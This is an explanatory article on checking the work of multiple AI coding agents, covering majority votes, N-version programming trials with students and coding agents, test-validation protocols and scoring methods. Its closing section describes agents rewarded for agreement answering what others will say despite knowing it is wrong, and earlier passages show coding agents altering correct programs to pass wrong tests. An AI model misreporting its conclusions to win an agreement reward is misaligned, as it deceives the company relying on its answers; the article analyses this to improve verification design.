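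A more accurate checker model corrected more errors, up to 9 per 100 cases. But when the first model was much weaker than the checker, a vote among the stronger model's eight answers beat the combination, so the company would do better to drop the weaker model than to keep correcting it. When the two models were closer in ability, combining them had no clear advantage over using the stronger one alone.

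A different kind of checker compares the agents' reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor, which works as follows:

1. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps that mean the same, so that the agents' arguments form a tree.
3. Where the tree branches, it gives another model the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch.
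4. That model picks the better-supported branch, and the system follows it to the next split or to an answer.

In the refund example, the agents might all calculate a daily rate of $1 but disagree about whether the day of cancellation counts as used. The auditor would see that one branch cites a clause in the specification, while the other only assumes that the day counts as used. It could then compare the two readings without solving the whole problem again.

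Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on problems with known answers to judge a branch by its evidence instead of its popularity. Across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions, AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on school word problems and 82% on competition mathematics.

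Those recovery rates leave out cases where the auditor overturned a correct majority, so the 3.2 points are a better guide to the auditor's value. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and stronger agents may leave fewer errors to correct. Training also requires labelled problems, so the method reduces the need for known answers in use but does not remove that need entirely.

### Estimate accuracy without labels

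Some methods try to estimate each agent's accuracy from the votes alone. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is right more than half the time whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. Two agents with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

With three agents there are three such equations, and solving them gives

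(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If the first agent agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The first agent is therefore right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979 that handles more than two possible answers and allows for agents that recognise some answers better than others. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's. It uses that guess to estimate how often each agent gives each answer when a particular answer is right. It then uses those estimates to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

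*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used this method to combine labels from two language models. Two models have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine the accuracy of each. The study therefore started from 400 human labels and included a prior expectation that the models would usually be right.

Once the company has estimates of accuracy, it can give better agents more weight. For questions with *K* possible answers, Ai and colleagues show that the best weight for an agent with accuracy *x* is

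ln[(*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)]

if errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers. On yes-or-no questions, an agent that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. Two of the weaker agents then can't outvote the stronger one, as they could when every vote counted equally. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracies from the correlations between models' answers, and their weighted votes beat a plain majority in their tests.

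All these estimates can be badly wrong when agents share mistakes, because weak agents that make the same errors can agree as often as strong ones, as with the two agents that agreed on 82% of questions. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share too much training material for the independence assumption to be safe. The paper shows that without that assumption, the company can get only a range of possible accuracies from the votes and any other assumptions it is willing to make.

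Dawid and Skene's method also fits graded scores poorly, because it sorts outputs into a few fixed classes, while the quality of an essay or a program may vary continuously. According to *AGORA* (2026), which proposes an alternative for panels of model judges, this mismatch leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the judges score more outputs.

Disagreement does give a minimum error rate without assuming independence. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence on a task as the chance that two of its programs give different outputs for the same input. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so

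error rate ≥ incoherence / 2

If four of five programs return 28 February for an input of 31 January and the fifth returns 3 March, 40% of the pairs disagree. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 20% for that input, so at least one of the five is wrong. This bound assumes that every input has exactly one right output. If the customer would accept either date, the programs can disagree without any of them being wrong.

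Valentin and colleagues had 16 models each write ten programs for every task in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of Python problems. Disagreement among the programs flagged about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model had made errors. On tasks without disagreement, the average error rate was still 5% for HumanEval and 19% for MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all tasks. Detection improved only slowly with more programs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, going from 10 to 50 programs per task raised the share of tasks with errors that were flagged from 72% to 81%, and the cost from $9 to $44.

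The measure was better at comparing models than at approving programs. Ranking the 16 models by how many tasks showed disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by checking their programs against the correct ones, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Ranking by disagreement works as long as better models are also more consistent. A model that wrote the same wrong program every time would have an incoherence of zero and rank first.

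## A full trial: 48 programs written from one specification

Votes alone can't show how often programs share a fault. To find out, researchers have to collect many programs written from one specification, run them on the same inputs and check every output against a trusted reference program. They have done this twice with the same specification, first with programs written by students in the 1980s and then with programs written by coding agents in 2026.

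### Voting among programs before AI

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a system runs them together and uses the majority output. Chen and Avizienis proposed it in 1978, borrowing from machines that carry spare components in case one breaks. Copies of a program all have the same faults, so the programs have to differ. The underlying idea is older, and according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two computers, meaning two people who did calculations.

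Engineers soon used the method in systems where a failure could kill people. Two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs' outputs differed. Boeing decided against separate programs for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

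Some advocates also proposed testing two programs by running them on a very large number of inputs and treating every matching output as correct, which would save working out the right answers by hand. This only works if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

### Twenty-seven programs written by students

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students to each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether any two consecutive points are more than a given distance apart. It then combines the results according to rules supplied with the input. It produces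 241 true-or-false values, the last of which is the launch decision.

The students worked separately, in Pascal, and received 15 sample inputs with the expected outputs. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same shared faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference program's.

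Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. (Some later summaries say that 24 programs failed at least once, but the original table shows 21.) Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed.

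One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

Some of the overlap came from programmers making the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees when they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of those programs failed 231 times because of it and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did.

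*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) also reports programs that failed on the same inputs because of different mistakes. Some inputs were special cases that caused trouble in several parts of the problem, so a program could get them wrong in more than one way.

### What the test statistic assumes

Knight and Leveson compared the number of coincident failures, meaning inputs on which two or more programs fail, with the number that independence predicts. If program *i* fails on a share *p*ᵢ of the inputs, the chances that none of the programs fails on an input, that exactly one does, and that two or more do are

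P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

P₁ = P₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)]

P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With T inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is μ = T × P₂₊. If K is the number observed, the test statistic is

*z* = (K − μ) / √(μ(1 − P₂₊))

If the formula were right, *z* would exceed 2.33 only about 1% of the time. It was 100.5.

The formula assumes that a program is equally likely to fail on every input. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program independently has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so the formula predicts that two programs will fail together on one input in a million. But a million inputs include 10,000 hard ones, and two programs will both fail on about 100 of those. Joint failures are a hundred times more common than predicted, even though neither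 programmer influenced the other.

If θ is the chance that a program fails on a particular input, the chance that two programs fail together on a random input is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The formula behind the test leaves out the variance, so it predicts too few coincident failures whenever some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) based their theory of multi-version software on a function like θ, which they called the intensity of coincident errors. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods and showed that the variety of methods makes coincident failures less likely, because inputs that are hard with one method may be easy with another.

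A large *z* therefore shows that failures overlap, but not why. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the reason makes no difference to people who rely on the programs. But anyone trying to prevent the failures needs to know which inputs are hard and what the programs do with them.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment. They argued that students using casual methods hadn't really done N-version programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that 200 tests were too few, that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that their own experiments had found few identical faults.

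In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, since the students had already tested their own programs. The UCLA specifications were longer mainly because they prescribed parts of the design, which leaves less room for diversity. The UCLA team had also counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. A NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, did test for independence and also rejected it.

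Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong output only if the programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong in any way. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has failed too. They had also repeated the vote on each of the 241 values separately and got the same results.

The reply deals well with the claim that the experiment was invalid. Neither side had evidence on whether a stricter process would reduce coincident failures. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, not that voting was useless. A vote among three of their programs failed on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with 702 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input per million.

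That difference matters most in aircraft, where regulators allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

### The same specification given to coding agents

Writing dozens of programs used to be too expensive for most projects, but coding agents have made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original launch specification to five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models in total. Each model made one attempt in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, which gave 69 attempts. The agents received 15 sample inputs with outputs, as the students had, and the number-comparison function that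 the specification requires.

Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Twelve produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and four produced one that gave a wrong output. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared them with a new reference program:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
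| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Coincident failures expected | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Test statistic *z* | 100.5 | 29.2 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' did, but majority votes among three agent programs failed more often than votes among three student programs. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have generated their random inputs differently, and the models may have seen the specification in training, as it has been public since 1986. Shape of Code adds that later studies with people found much lower failure rates, so the students may have been a weak standard.

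The lower *z* doesn't show that the agents' programs were closer to independent. The worst program failed so often that it accounts for about three quarters of the 115 expected coincident failures. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429.

Using different agents and languages did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. The 21 programs that failed at least once make 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems. It was true of 63% of pairs written in the same language and 55% of pairs in different languages.

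In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) attributes the 1986 result to the programmers' similar training and suggests that language models may have a similar weakness. Similar training may well contribute, but programs from both universities shared faults, and Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might simply be harder than others. The agents' main fault is consistent with either explanation.

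### A plain error about circles

Two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14, caused most of the shared failures. Condition 9 is met if the data include three points, a set number of places apart, that don't fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program has to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points, but many of the agents' programs computed the circle that passes through all three.

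The two circles are the same when the points form a triangle with no angle larger than 90 degrees. When one angle is larger, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

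The fault often doesn't change the result, because Condition 9 is true if any set of three points fails to fit. A false alarm matters only when all the other sets fit. The circle fault caused failures on only 419 of the million inputs. A program that fails this rarely has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and a 95% chance of catching the fault would require about 7,000.

This condition is tricky to program, but the specification is clear. The condition is whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. The specification doesn't mention a circle through the points, and a programmer who draws the example above can see which reading is right. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that explanation doesn't fit this one well.

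### A true ambiguity about angles

Conditions 3 and 10 are true if three points bend away from a straight line by more than a given amount, EPSILON. This means the angle at the middle point is less than π − EPSILON or more than π + EPSILON, in radians. The angle can be measured in two directions, and according to the specification's glossary, "either can be used in this problem". The two measurements add up to 2π.

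That would be correct with exact arithmetic. But the specification also requires programs to compare numbers to only six significant digits, so which angle a program measures can matter. Suppose EPSILON is 3.1 and the smaller angle is 0.0415910. This is below the lower limit of 0.0415927, so the condition is true. A program that measures the larger angle gets 6.2415943 and compares it with the upper limit of 6.2415927. Both are 6.24159 to six digits, so the program treats them as equal and the condition is false.

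Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the larger angle, while the reference program measured the smaller one. The trial counted the difference as a failure, although the specification allows both. Voting could not recover a single right answer for these inputs because there wasn't one. The remedy is to change the specification, as it is when a split vote reveals a gap.

Four of the students had run into a related problem by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are also equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at six digits of precision. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of numerical analysis, and wrote that none of the shared faults they had found came from an ambiguity in the specification.

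### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 triples in all. Out of a million random inputs, a triple failed on 131 on average, compared with 387 for a single program. No triple failed on more than 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469. Of the triples, 11,844 (68%) had no failures, compared with 27 of the 48 single programs (56%). Having no failures in a million inputs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about three per million.

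The drop from 387 to 131 looks like a large gain, but it depends heavily on one program. The 48 programs failed 18,597 times in total, and the worst program accounts for 10,469 of those failures, or 56%. (In the 1986 trial, one program accounts for 51%.) The paper doesn't list each program's failures. They can be worked out from the averages, percentiles and pair counts that it does publish, which fit this pattern exactly:

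| Number of programs | Failures each | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | |
| 16 | 419 | Circle fault |
| 1 | 969 | Circle fault and others |
| 1 | 10,469 | Circle fault and others |
| 1 | 435 | Faults that no other program shares |
| 2 | 10 | Measuring the larger angle |

On this calculation, which is not in the paper, 18 programs share the circle fault. A triple fails on the 419 inputs if it contains at least two of the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of them and 30 ways to add a program without the fault, and there are 816 ways to choose three of them:

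153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 triples

Another 46 triples contain both of the programs that measure the larger angle. This brings the total to 5,452, which matches the number of triples that failed. Assigning 419 failures to each triple in the first group and 10 to each in the second also reproduces the published average of 130.99.

The same calculation shows what voting removed:

| Source of failures | Average for one program | Average for a vote among three |
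|---|---|---|
| Faults in one program only | 229.9 | 0 |
| Circle fault | 157.1 | 131.0 |
| Angle ambiguity | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387.4 | 131.0 |

Voting removed every failure that only one program had, but only a sixth of the failures caused by the circle fault. The size of the gain depends heavily on the worst program. Without it, a single program averages 173 failures and a vote averages 123, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

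The gain is still useful, because someone who picks one program at random might get the worst one, and voting protects against that. Littlewood and colleagues similarly argued for using several programs as insurance against a single version that turns out unusually unreliable.

Larger votes would slowly reduce the circle failures too, because fewer than half of the programs have the fault. Programs with the fault would form a majority in 27% of groups of five and 19% of groups of nine, compared with 31% of triples. A vote among all 48 would be right on every input, by at least 30 to 18. But if 30 programs had the fault and 18 didn't, a single program chosen at random would have it 63% of the time, and programs with the fault would form a majority in 69% of triples.

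Choosing the right agent would have worked better than voting, because none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests ever failed. But the trial covers only one small specification, with one attempt for each combination of model and language, so another run might favour a different agent.

### What a company would see without a reference program

Ron and colleagues could trace the circle fault because they had a reference program to compare with. A company with only three programs would see only how the votes fell on the 419 inputs:

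| Programs in the triple with the circle fault | Triples | Vote on the 419 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,060 | 3–0, right |
| One | 7,830 | 2–1, right |
| Two | 4,590 | 2–1, wrong |
| Three | 816 | 3–0, wrong |

The majority is right in 63% of the triples when the vote splits, no better than a single program on the same inputs, and in 83% when the vote is unanimous. In the triples with two faulty programs, the sound program loses every split vote and would look like the one that needs fixing.

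A reference program can't reveal a fault that it shares with every program it checks, as Knight and Leveson acknowledged about theirs. Ron and colleagues wrote their reference program in Python and checked it with 82 unit tests. The 27 programs that matched it on all million inputs are good evidence that it was correct, but this evidence is also agreement between programs, so it can't rule out a fault they all share.

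The company can still do better than taking the majority answer if it investigates splits among its three programs during testing. The specification settles the question about circles, so someone who worked out one of the disputed cases by hand would find the fault. Majority voting gets the 419 inputs wrong with 31% of the triples, while investigating splits would miss the fault only in the 5% where all three programs have it.

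## Use a majority of programs to decide which tests are valid

Investigating a split takes someone who can work out the right output by hand. A company could try to save that work by having agents write tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. But the tests may be wrong too. One proposal is to accept a test if most of the programs pass it, on the theory that such a test is probably right.

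### Code and tests that share a mistake

An agent that writes tests for its own program can build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests, as TDD-Agent did. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh et al., 2026) calls this a "circularity of error". Tests written from the code check that the code does what it already does, so they pass even when it does the wrong thing.

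Having a different agent write the tests creates another risk, because an incorrect test can lead the coding agent to break a correct program. *MineValiCoder* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the square of a number. If a test wrongly gives 6 as the expected output for 4, the coding agent may change the function to return x + 2.

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) reports signs of this in AgentCoder, a system in which one agent writes tests and another revises the program until it passes them. With GPT-OSS-120B, AgentCoder solved 52.1% of 80 programming problems, while simply asking the model for a program solved 57.5%. Most of the loss came on easy problems, where the success rate fell from 96% to 80%, presumably because there were more correct programs that revision could break. But unchecked tests don't always do harm, since AgentCoder also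 raised GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 45.0% to 57.5%.

### The Dixit-inspired protocol

In March 2026 a software developer proposed a way to keep wrong tests out, in *grounding coding agents via dixit*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dixit is a party game in which a player gives a clue that some of the others, but not all, should be able to guess. By analogy, a useful test is one that some programs fail but most pass. The protocol works like this:

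1. Several agents, called coders, each write a program from the same specification. They work in isolation and don't know that other agents exist.
2. Other agents, called testers, each propose a test. They see the specification but none of the programs.
3. A simple script with no AI in it runs each test 20 times on every program. A program passes only if it passes all 20 runs.
4. If every program passes, the test is too easy. If more than 40% of the programs fail, it is too hard. Otherwise the script accepts it.
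5. A tester whose test was too easy or too hard learns only that, and tries again. After two tests in a row that are too hard, the script suspends the tester, but it tries those tests again in later rounds in case the programs have improved.
6. Every coder must pass all the accepted tests before the next round. It learns the numbers of the tests it failed but never sees the tests themselves.

The script calls a person in three situations. A coder may still fail an accepted test after several attempts, which means either the coder or the test is at fault. All the testers may be suspended, perhaps because the coders share a blind spot. Or the testers may run out of tests the script will accept, which could mean that the programs are finished or that the testers are too weak to find the remaining faults.

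The protocol relies on the specification as a focal point, so a test that most coders pass should reflect the specification's natural meaning. The script only counts passes and failures, so persuasive arguments can't affect what it accepts.

Nobody has shown that the design works. When the post appeared, the developer was still building experiments to try it, and listed four limits:

- There is no evidence yet that the protocol works.
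- Agents may agree because they share training data or other biases, and not because of what the specification means.
- The specification may not describe what people want.
- The 20 runs, the two failures before a suspension and the 60% majority are guesses.

*dixit inspired grounding of coding agents*, an earlier version of the post, adds that the protocol doesn't define how different the coders need to be.

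### One round with five coders

Suppose five coders have written programs for the specification "Return the date one month later." With five programs, the script accepts a test if three or four of them pass it. Three testers make these proposals:

| Input | Expected output | Programs that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2026 | 10 March 2026 | 5 | Too easy |
| 10 December 2026 | 10 January 2027 | 4 | Accepted |
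| 30 April 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 0 | Too hard |

One program fails the December test because it never advances the year. Its coder learns only that the program failed test 1, so it has to reread the specification and check its code. Once the coder fixes the mistake, all five programs pass and the next round can start.

The April test is right only if the customer wants the month-end rule. The script rejects the test either way, because none of the coders thought of that rule.

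The script also throws away the February test. That is a weakness, because a coder that changes its program to pass another test could break the ordinary case without failing any remaining test. The company should keep the easy tests and run them after every change.

The 20 runs are meant to catch tests that pass or fail at random. The earlier version of the post considers a test that passes two times in three. The chance of a program passing it 20 times in a row is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003. The post gives this figure but writes the calculation as 0.5²⁰, which is about one in a million and applies to a test that passes half the time.

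Tests that fail only occasionally are harder to catch. Suppose a test depends on timing, so that even a correct program fails it 1% of the time. Each program then has an 82% chance of passing all 20 runs. With five correct programs, there is a 59% chance that three or four of them pass, and the script accepts the test as useful. Running the test 200 times on each program lowers that chance to 2%, but the script would still have a 59% chance of accepting a test that fails 0.1% of the time. It would be better to finish all the runs and set aside any test that the same program both passes and fails.

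### How the rule can remove the right answer

In the next round, a tester proposes a test that expects 28 February for the input 31 January 2026. Four programs return 28 February and the fifth returns 3 March. The customer, who lends equipment, wanted 3 March, but the specification has no rule for missing days.

Four of the five programs pass, so the script accepts the test. The fifth coder learns that it failed test 2. It can reread the specification, notice that missing days are not covered, and pass by switching to the other common convention, which returns 28 February. If it never thought of that change, the script would call a person, who might discover that the test was wrong. A more capable coder is more likely to think of the change, so the faulty test is more likely to go unnoticed.

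A tester that understood the customer would do no better. Only one of the five programs passes the tester's test for 3 March, so the script rejects the test as too hard. After a second such test, the script suspends the tester. Once the fifth coder has changed its program, none of the five could pass.

Before the round, comparing the five programs' outputs for 31 January would have revealed the gap in the specification. The developer suggests running the finished programs on random inputs and looking for disagreements, but this input would no longer reveal the gap because all five programs now agree on it. An ordinary vote would also have chosen 28 February, but it would have left one program with a different answer.

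The 48 programs written from the launch specification give a rough idea of how often this might happen. By the earlier calculation, 18 of them share the fault about circles. Suppose the coders' five programs are drawn at random from the 48, and testers propose both the right and the wrong output for an input that triggers the fault. The script would accept the right test in 65% of groups and the wrong one in 26%. In the other 9% all five programs agree, so it would accept neither. Accepting the right test improves on a vote, because one or two coders then have to fix a faulty program, but accepting the wrong one makes one or two coders put the fault into a correct program.

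### Keep a record of every forced change

The company can keep the benefit and still see the disagreement if it adds a few steps:

1. Save each coder's original program.
2. Whenever an accepted test makes a coder change its program, log the input, the old output and the new one.
3. Look for the sentence in the specification that settles the expected output. If there isn't one, ask the customer before making any coder change.
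4. At the end, compare the original programs as well as the final ones on new inputs, and read the tests that the suspended testers proposed.

For the 31 January test, the log would show that the fifth program changed its answer from 3 March to 28 February and that no sentence in the specification required the change. For the December test, "one month later" determines the year, so nobody needs to ask the customer. The extra storage adds little, since the protocol already has to save and restore the agents' states.

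Looking for the sentence that supports each test may also produce better tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) recommends writing a short list of rules and turning each one into a check. Tests written this way caught more bugs and rejected correct code less often, because the testers no longer had to guess the intended behaviour. The evidence comes from small functions with incomplete specifications, and the study found no errors to catch in algorithmic logic.

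Silva and Perera's system, BACE, protects correct programs in other ways. It treats the one to three examples in a problem's description as certainly right and all but rules out any program that fails one. For the date function, a single example showing that 31 January leads to 3 March would have ruled out the four majority programs. BACE also tries to keep at least one program from each group of programs that behave alike, even if the group looks less promising. When it finds an input on which two similar programs differ, it adds a test for each output, although at least one of the tests must be wrong.

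BACE solved 72.5% of the 80 problems with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 67.5% for the best rival system. Much of this success came from the known examples. On the 37 hardest problems, asking for one program solved 26.1%, and repeatedly revising a pool of programs with only the examples as a guide solved 41.4%. Adding a fixed set of generated tests raised this to 44.1%, and improving the tests along the way raised it to 49.6%. These rates varied by several points from run to run, so the gain from the fixed tests could be due to chance.

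None of these steps would reveal a misreading shared by all the coders and testers, unless one of the known examples contradicted it.

### Tested methods for scoring code and tests together

The idea of letting programs and tests judge each other is older than the Dixit proposal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had one model write many programs and many tests for the same problem. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is

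number of programs × number of tests they pass

In the paper's example, two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, and a single program that passes four tests scores 4, so CodeT picks one of the pair. The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree. CodeT would also choose 28 February for the date function, but it would not change the losing program. *SPARK* (2026) uses the same scoring rule and breaks ties by code quality.

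Later methods try to give good tests more influence. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACES* that a test is useful if correct programs pass it more often than wrong ones, even if its expected output is wrong. To estimate this, ACES leaves out one test, ranks the programs by the remaining tests and checks whether higher-ranked programs tend to pass the omitted test. Tests that contradict the ranking lose influence, and tests that every program passes have none. On HumanEval, ACES picked a correct program for 84.2% of problems, compared with 80.5% for choosing the program that passed the most tests and 78.0% for CodeT. ACES depends on the other tests being good enough to rank the programs. In another problem set, the tests mostly favoured wrong programs on 14 problems, and no method solved more than one of these.

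Of the methods that have been tested, *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar to the Dixit protocol. In each round, it picks the test that the most programs pass, excluding tests that all of them pass, and has the model repair the programs that fail it. Unlike the Dixit coders, the model sees the test. CoSPlay also rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, excluding tests that none pass, because that test may share a mistake with the programs that pass it. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, and the share of problems solved from 22.1% to 33.2%. CodeT solved 22.9% with the same model. CURE, a 2025 model trained on problems with known-correct tests, solved 32.9%.

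The gains were smaller with stronger models, such as from 65.7% to 68.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Hu and colleagues explain that a very weak model writes so many wrong tests that passing them means little, while a very strong one makes few mistakes to repair.

CoSPlay could lose the right answer for 31 January even faster than the Dixit protocol, since it would repair the program that returns 3 March and might also rewrite the test that supports that answer. The published results can't show how often this happens, because competition problems usually have one correct behaviour and their descriptions are written to make it clear.

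These are the gains over a single program from the same model. The rows use different problems, so they don't show which method is best:

| Method | Model | Problems | One program | Method's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT | code-davinci-002 | HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| ACES | GPT-3.5 Turbo | HumanEval | 68.4% | 84.2% |
| CoSPlay | Qwen2.5-7B | Four sets of harder problems | 19.0% | 33.2% |
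| BACE | GPT-OSS-120B | LiveCodeBench | 57.5% | 72.5% |

Taherkhani and colleagues use programs to choose tests, as the Dixit rule does, but they don't change the programs afterwards. Their system picks the best program with a score like CodeT's and discards every test that this program fails. On a set of hard Python problems, the share of valid tests rose from 72% to 86% with GPT-5 Mini and from 51% to 90% with the smaller Gemma model, and the system kept at least 90% of the valid tests. They also examined 100 invalid tests. In 28, the expected behaviour was not in the specification. In another 12, the specification was ambiguous or incomplete, so a company would want to review those tests before a script deletes them.

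A more exact calculation from the same test results adds little. *B4* (Chen, 2024) used probability theory to choose among programs when both the programs and the tests may be wrong, and beat the best earlier rule by up to 50% in relative terms in the hardest settings. B4 uses an approximation, so *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) checked whether an exact calculation would change the choice. With B4's default settings, the choice was the same in all 6,456 comparisons, most of them on records of CoSPlay's runs. A company that has already run its tests would therefore do better to put its effort into new tests or a few known answers than into a more exact calculation.

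## When agents are rewarded for agreeing

An agent that writes a billing program usually gains nothing by matching what other agents write. But if the company pays agents for agreeing, or uses agreement as the reward when training a model, an agent does best by giving the answer the others will give, even if it has worked out that they are wrong.

### Honesty is one equilibrium among several

Suppose the company pays each agent $1 if its refund matches the majority's. A clause in the specification makes $22 the right refund, but the clause is easy to miss. These are one agent's payoffs:

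| | Most others answer $21 | Most others answer $22 |
|---|---|---|
| You answer $21 | $1 | $0 |
| You answer $22 | $0 | $1 |

The table would look the same if $21 were the right answer. An agent that has found the clause, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the others missed it, earns 80 cents on average by answering $21 and 20 cents by answering $22. If it answers $21, the company loses a vote from an agent that knew the right answer.

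If every agent reads the clause and answers $22, none of them gains by changing its answer, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium if they all answer $21, or if they all answer $31 because it is the only amount in the question. Copying $31 takes less work than reading the clause and earns the same reward.

Designers of paid votes hope that the truth will be the focal point. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) proposed such a vote for Ethereum, whose programs cannot observe facts such as the dollar price of its currency, ether. Each participant first submits a scrambled version of the price, to hide it from the others, and then reveals it. The system sorts the revealed prices and pays everyone whose price falls in the middle half. If most reports are near $2,000, someone who reports $2,500 earns nothing.

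Buterin called the truth "arguably the most powerful Schelling point out there" and compared the scheme to police questioning suspects in separate rooms. Suspects who tell the truth can easily give matching accounts, while liars have to agree on a particular lie. The argument is good when lies and mistakes differ from one another. It is weaker for language models, which can default to the same wrong answer without coordinating. The experiments on focal points showed that models also respond to rewards for matching.

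The proposal covered calculations as well as prices. Several computers would do the same work, and the system would pay those that returned the most common result. To save money, one computer could do all the work while the others repeated a random 1% of it. A company that paid its billing agents for matching each other's answers would be using much the same scheme.

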